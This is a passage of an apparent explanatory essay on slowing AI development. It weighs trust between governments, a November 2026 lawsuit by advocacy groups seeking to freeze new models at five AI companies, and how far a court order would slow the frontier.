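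None of this has slowed AI, and keeping humans in control of a system doesn't necessarily require anyone to develop it more slowly. If the two governments are in the middle range of Grace's game, where each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so, honest reports of accidents through the incident channel might still help them build that trust. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need inspections and penalties.

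*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that the groups rely on California's law against unfair competition, and that one of the practices they call unlawful is using AI to improve itself.

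A court order would bind five competitors at once, and a judge could punish any that disobeyed, so none would have to fear losing ground to the other four. It wouldn't bind developers in China. If the five companies produced 80% of frontier progress and other developers replaced a quarter of that, a complete halt by the five would slow the frontier by 60%, more than the half-speed setting would.

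The order would also keep safer new models from customers along with more dangerous ones. Someone who would choose half speed on the magic dial might reasonably oppose the order, or support it in the hope that the threat of a freeze would push the companies towards a milder agreement. The day after the groups filed the suit, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response, so the suit had not yet slowed anything.
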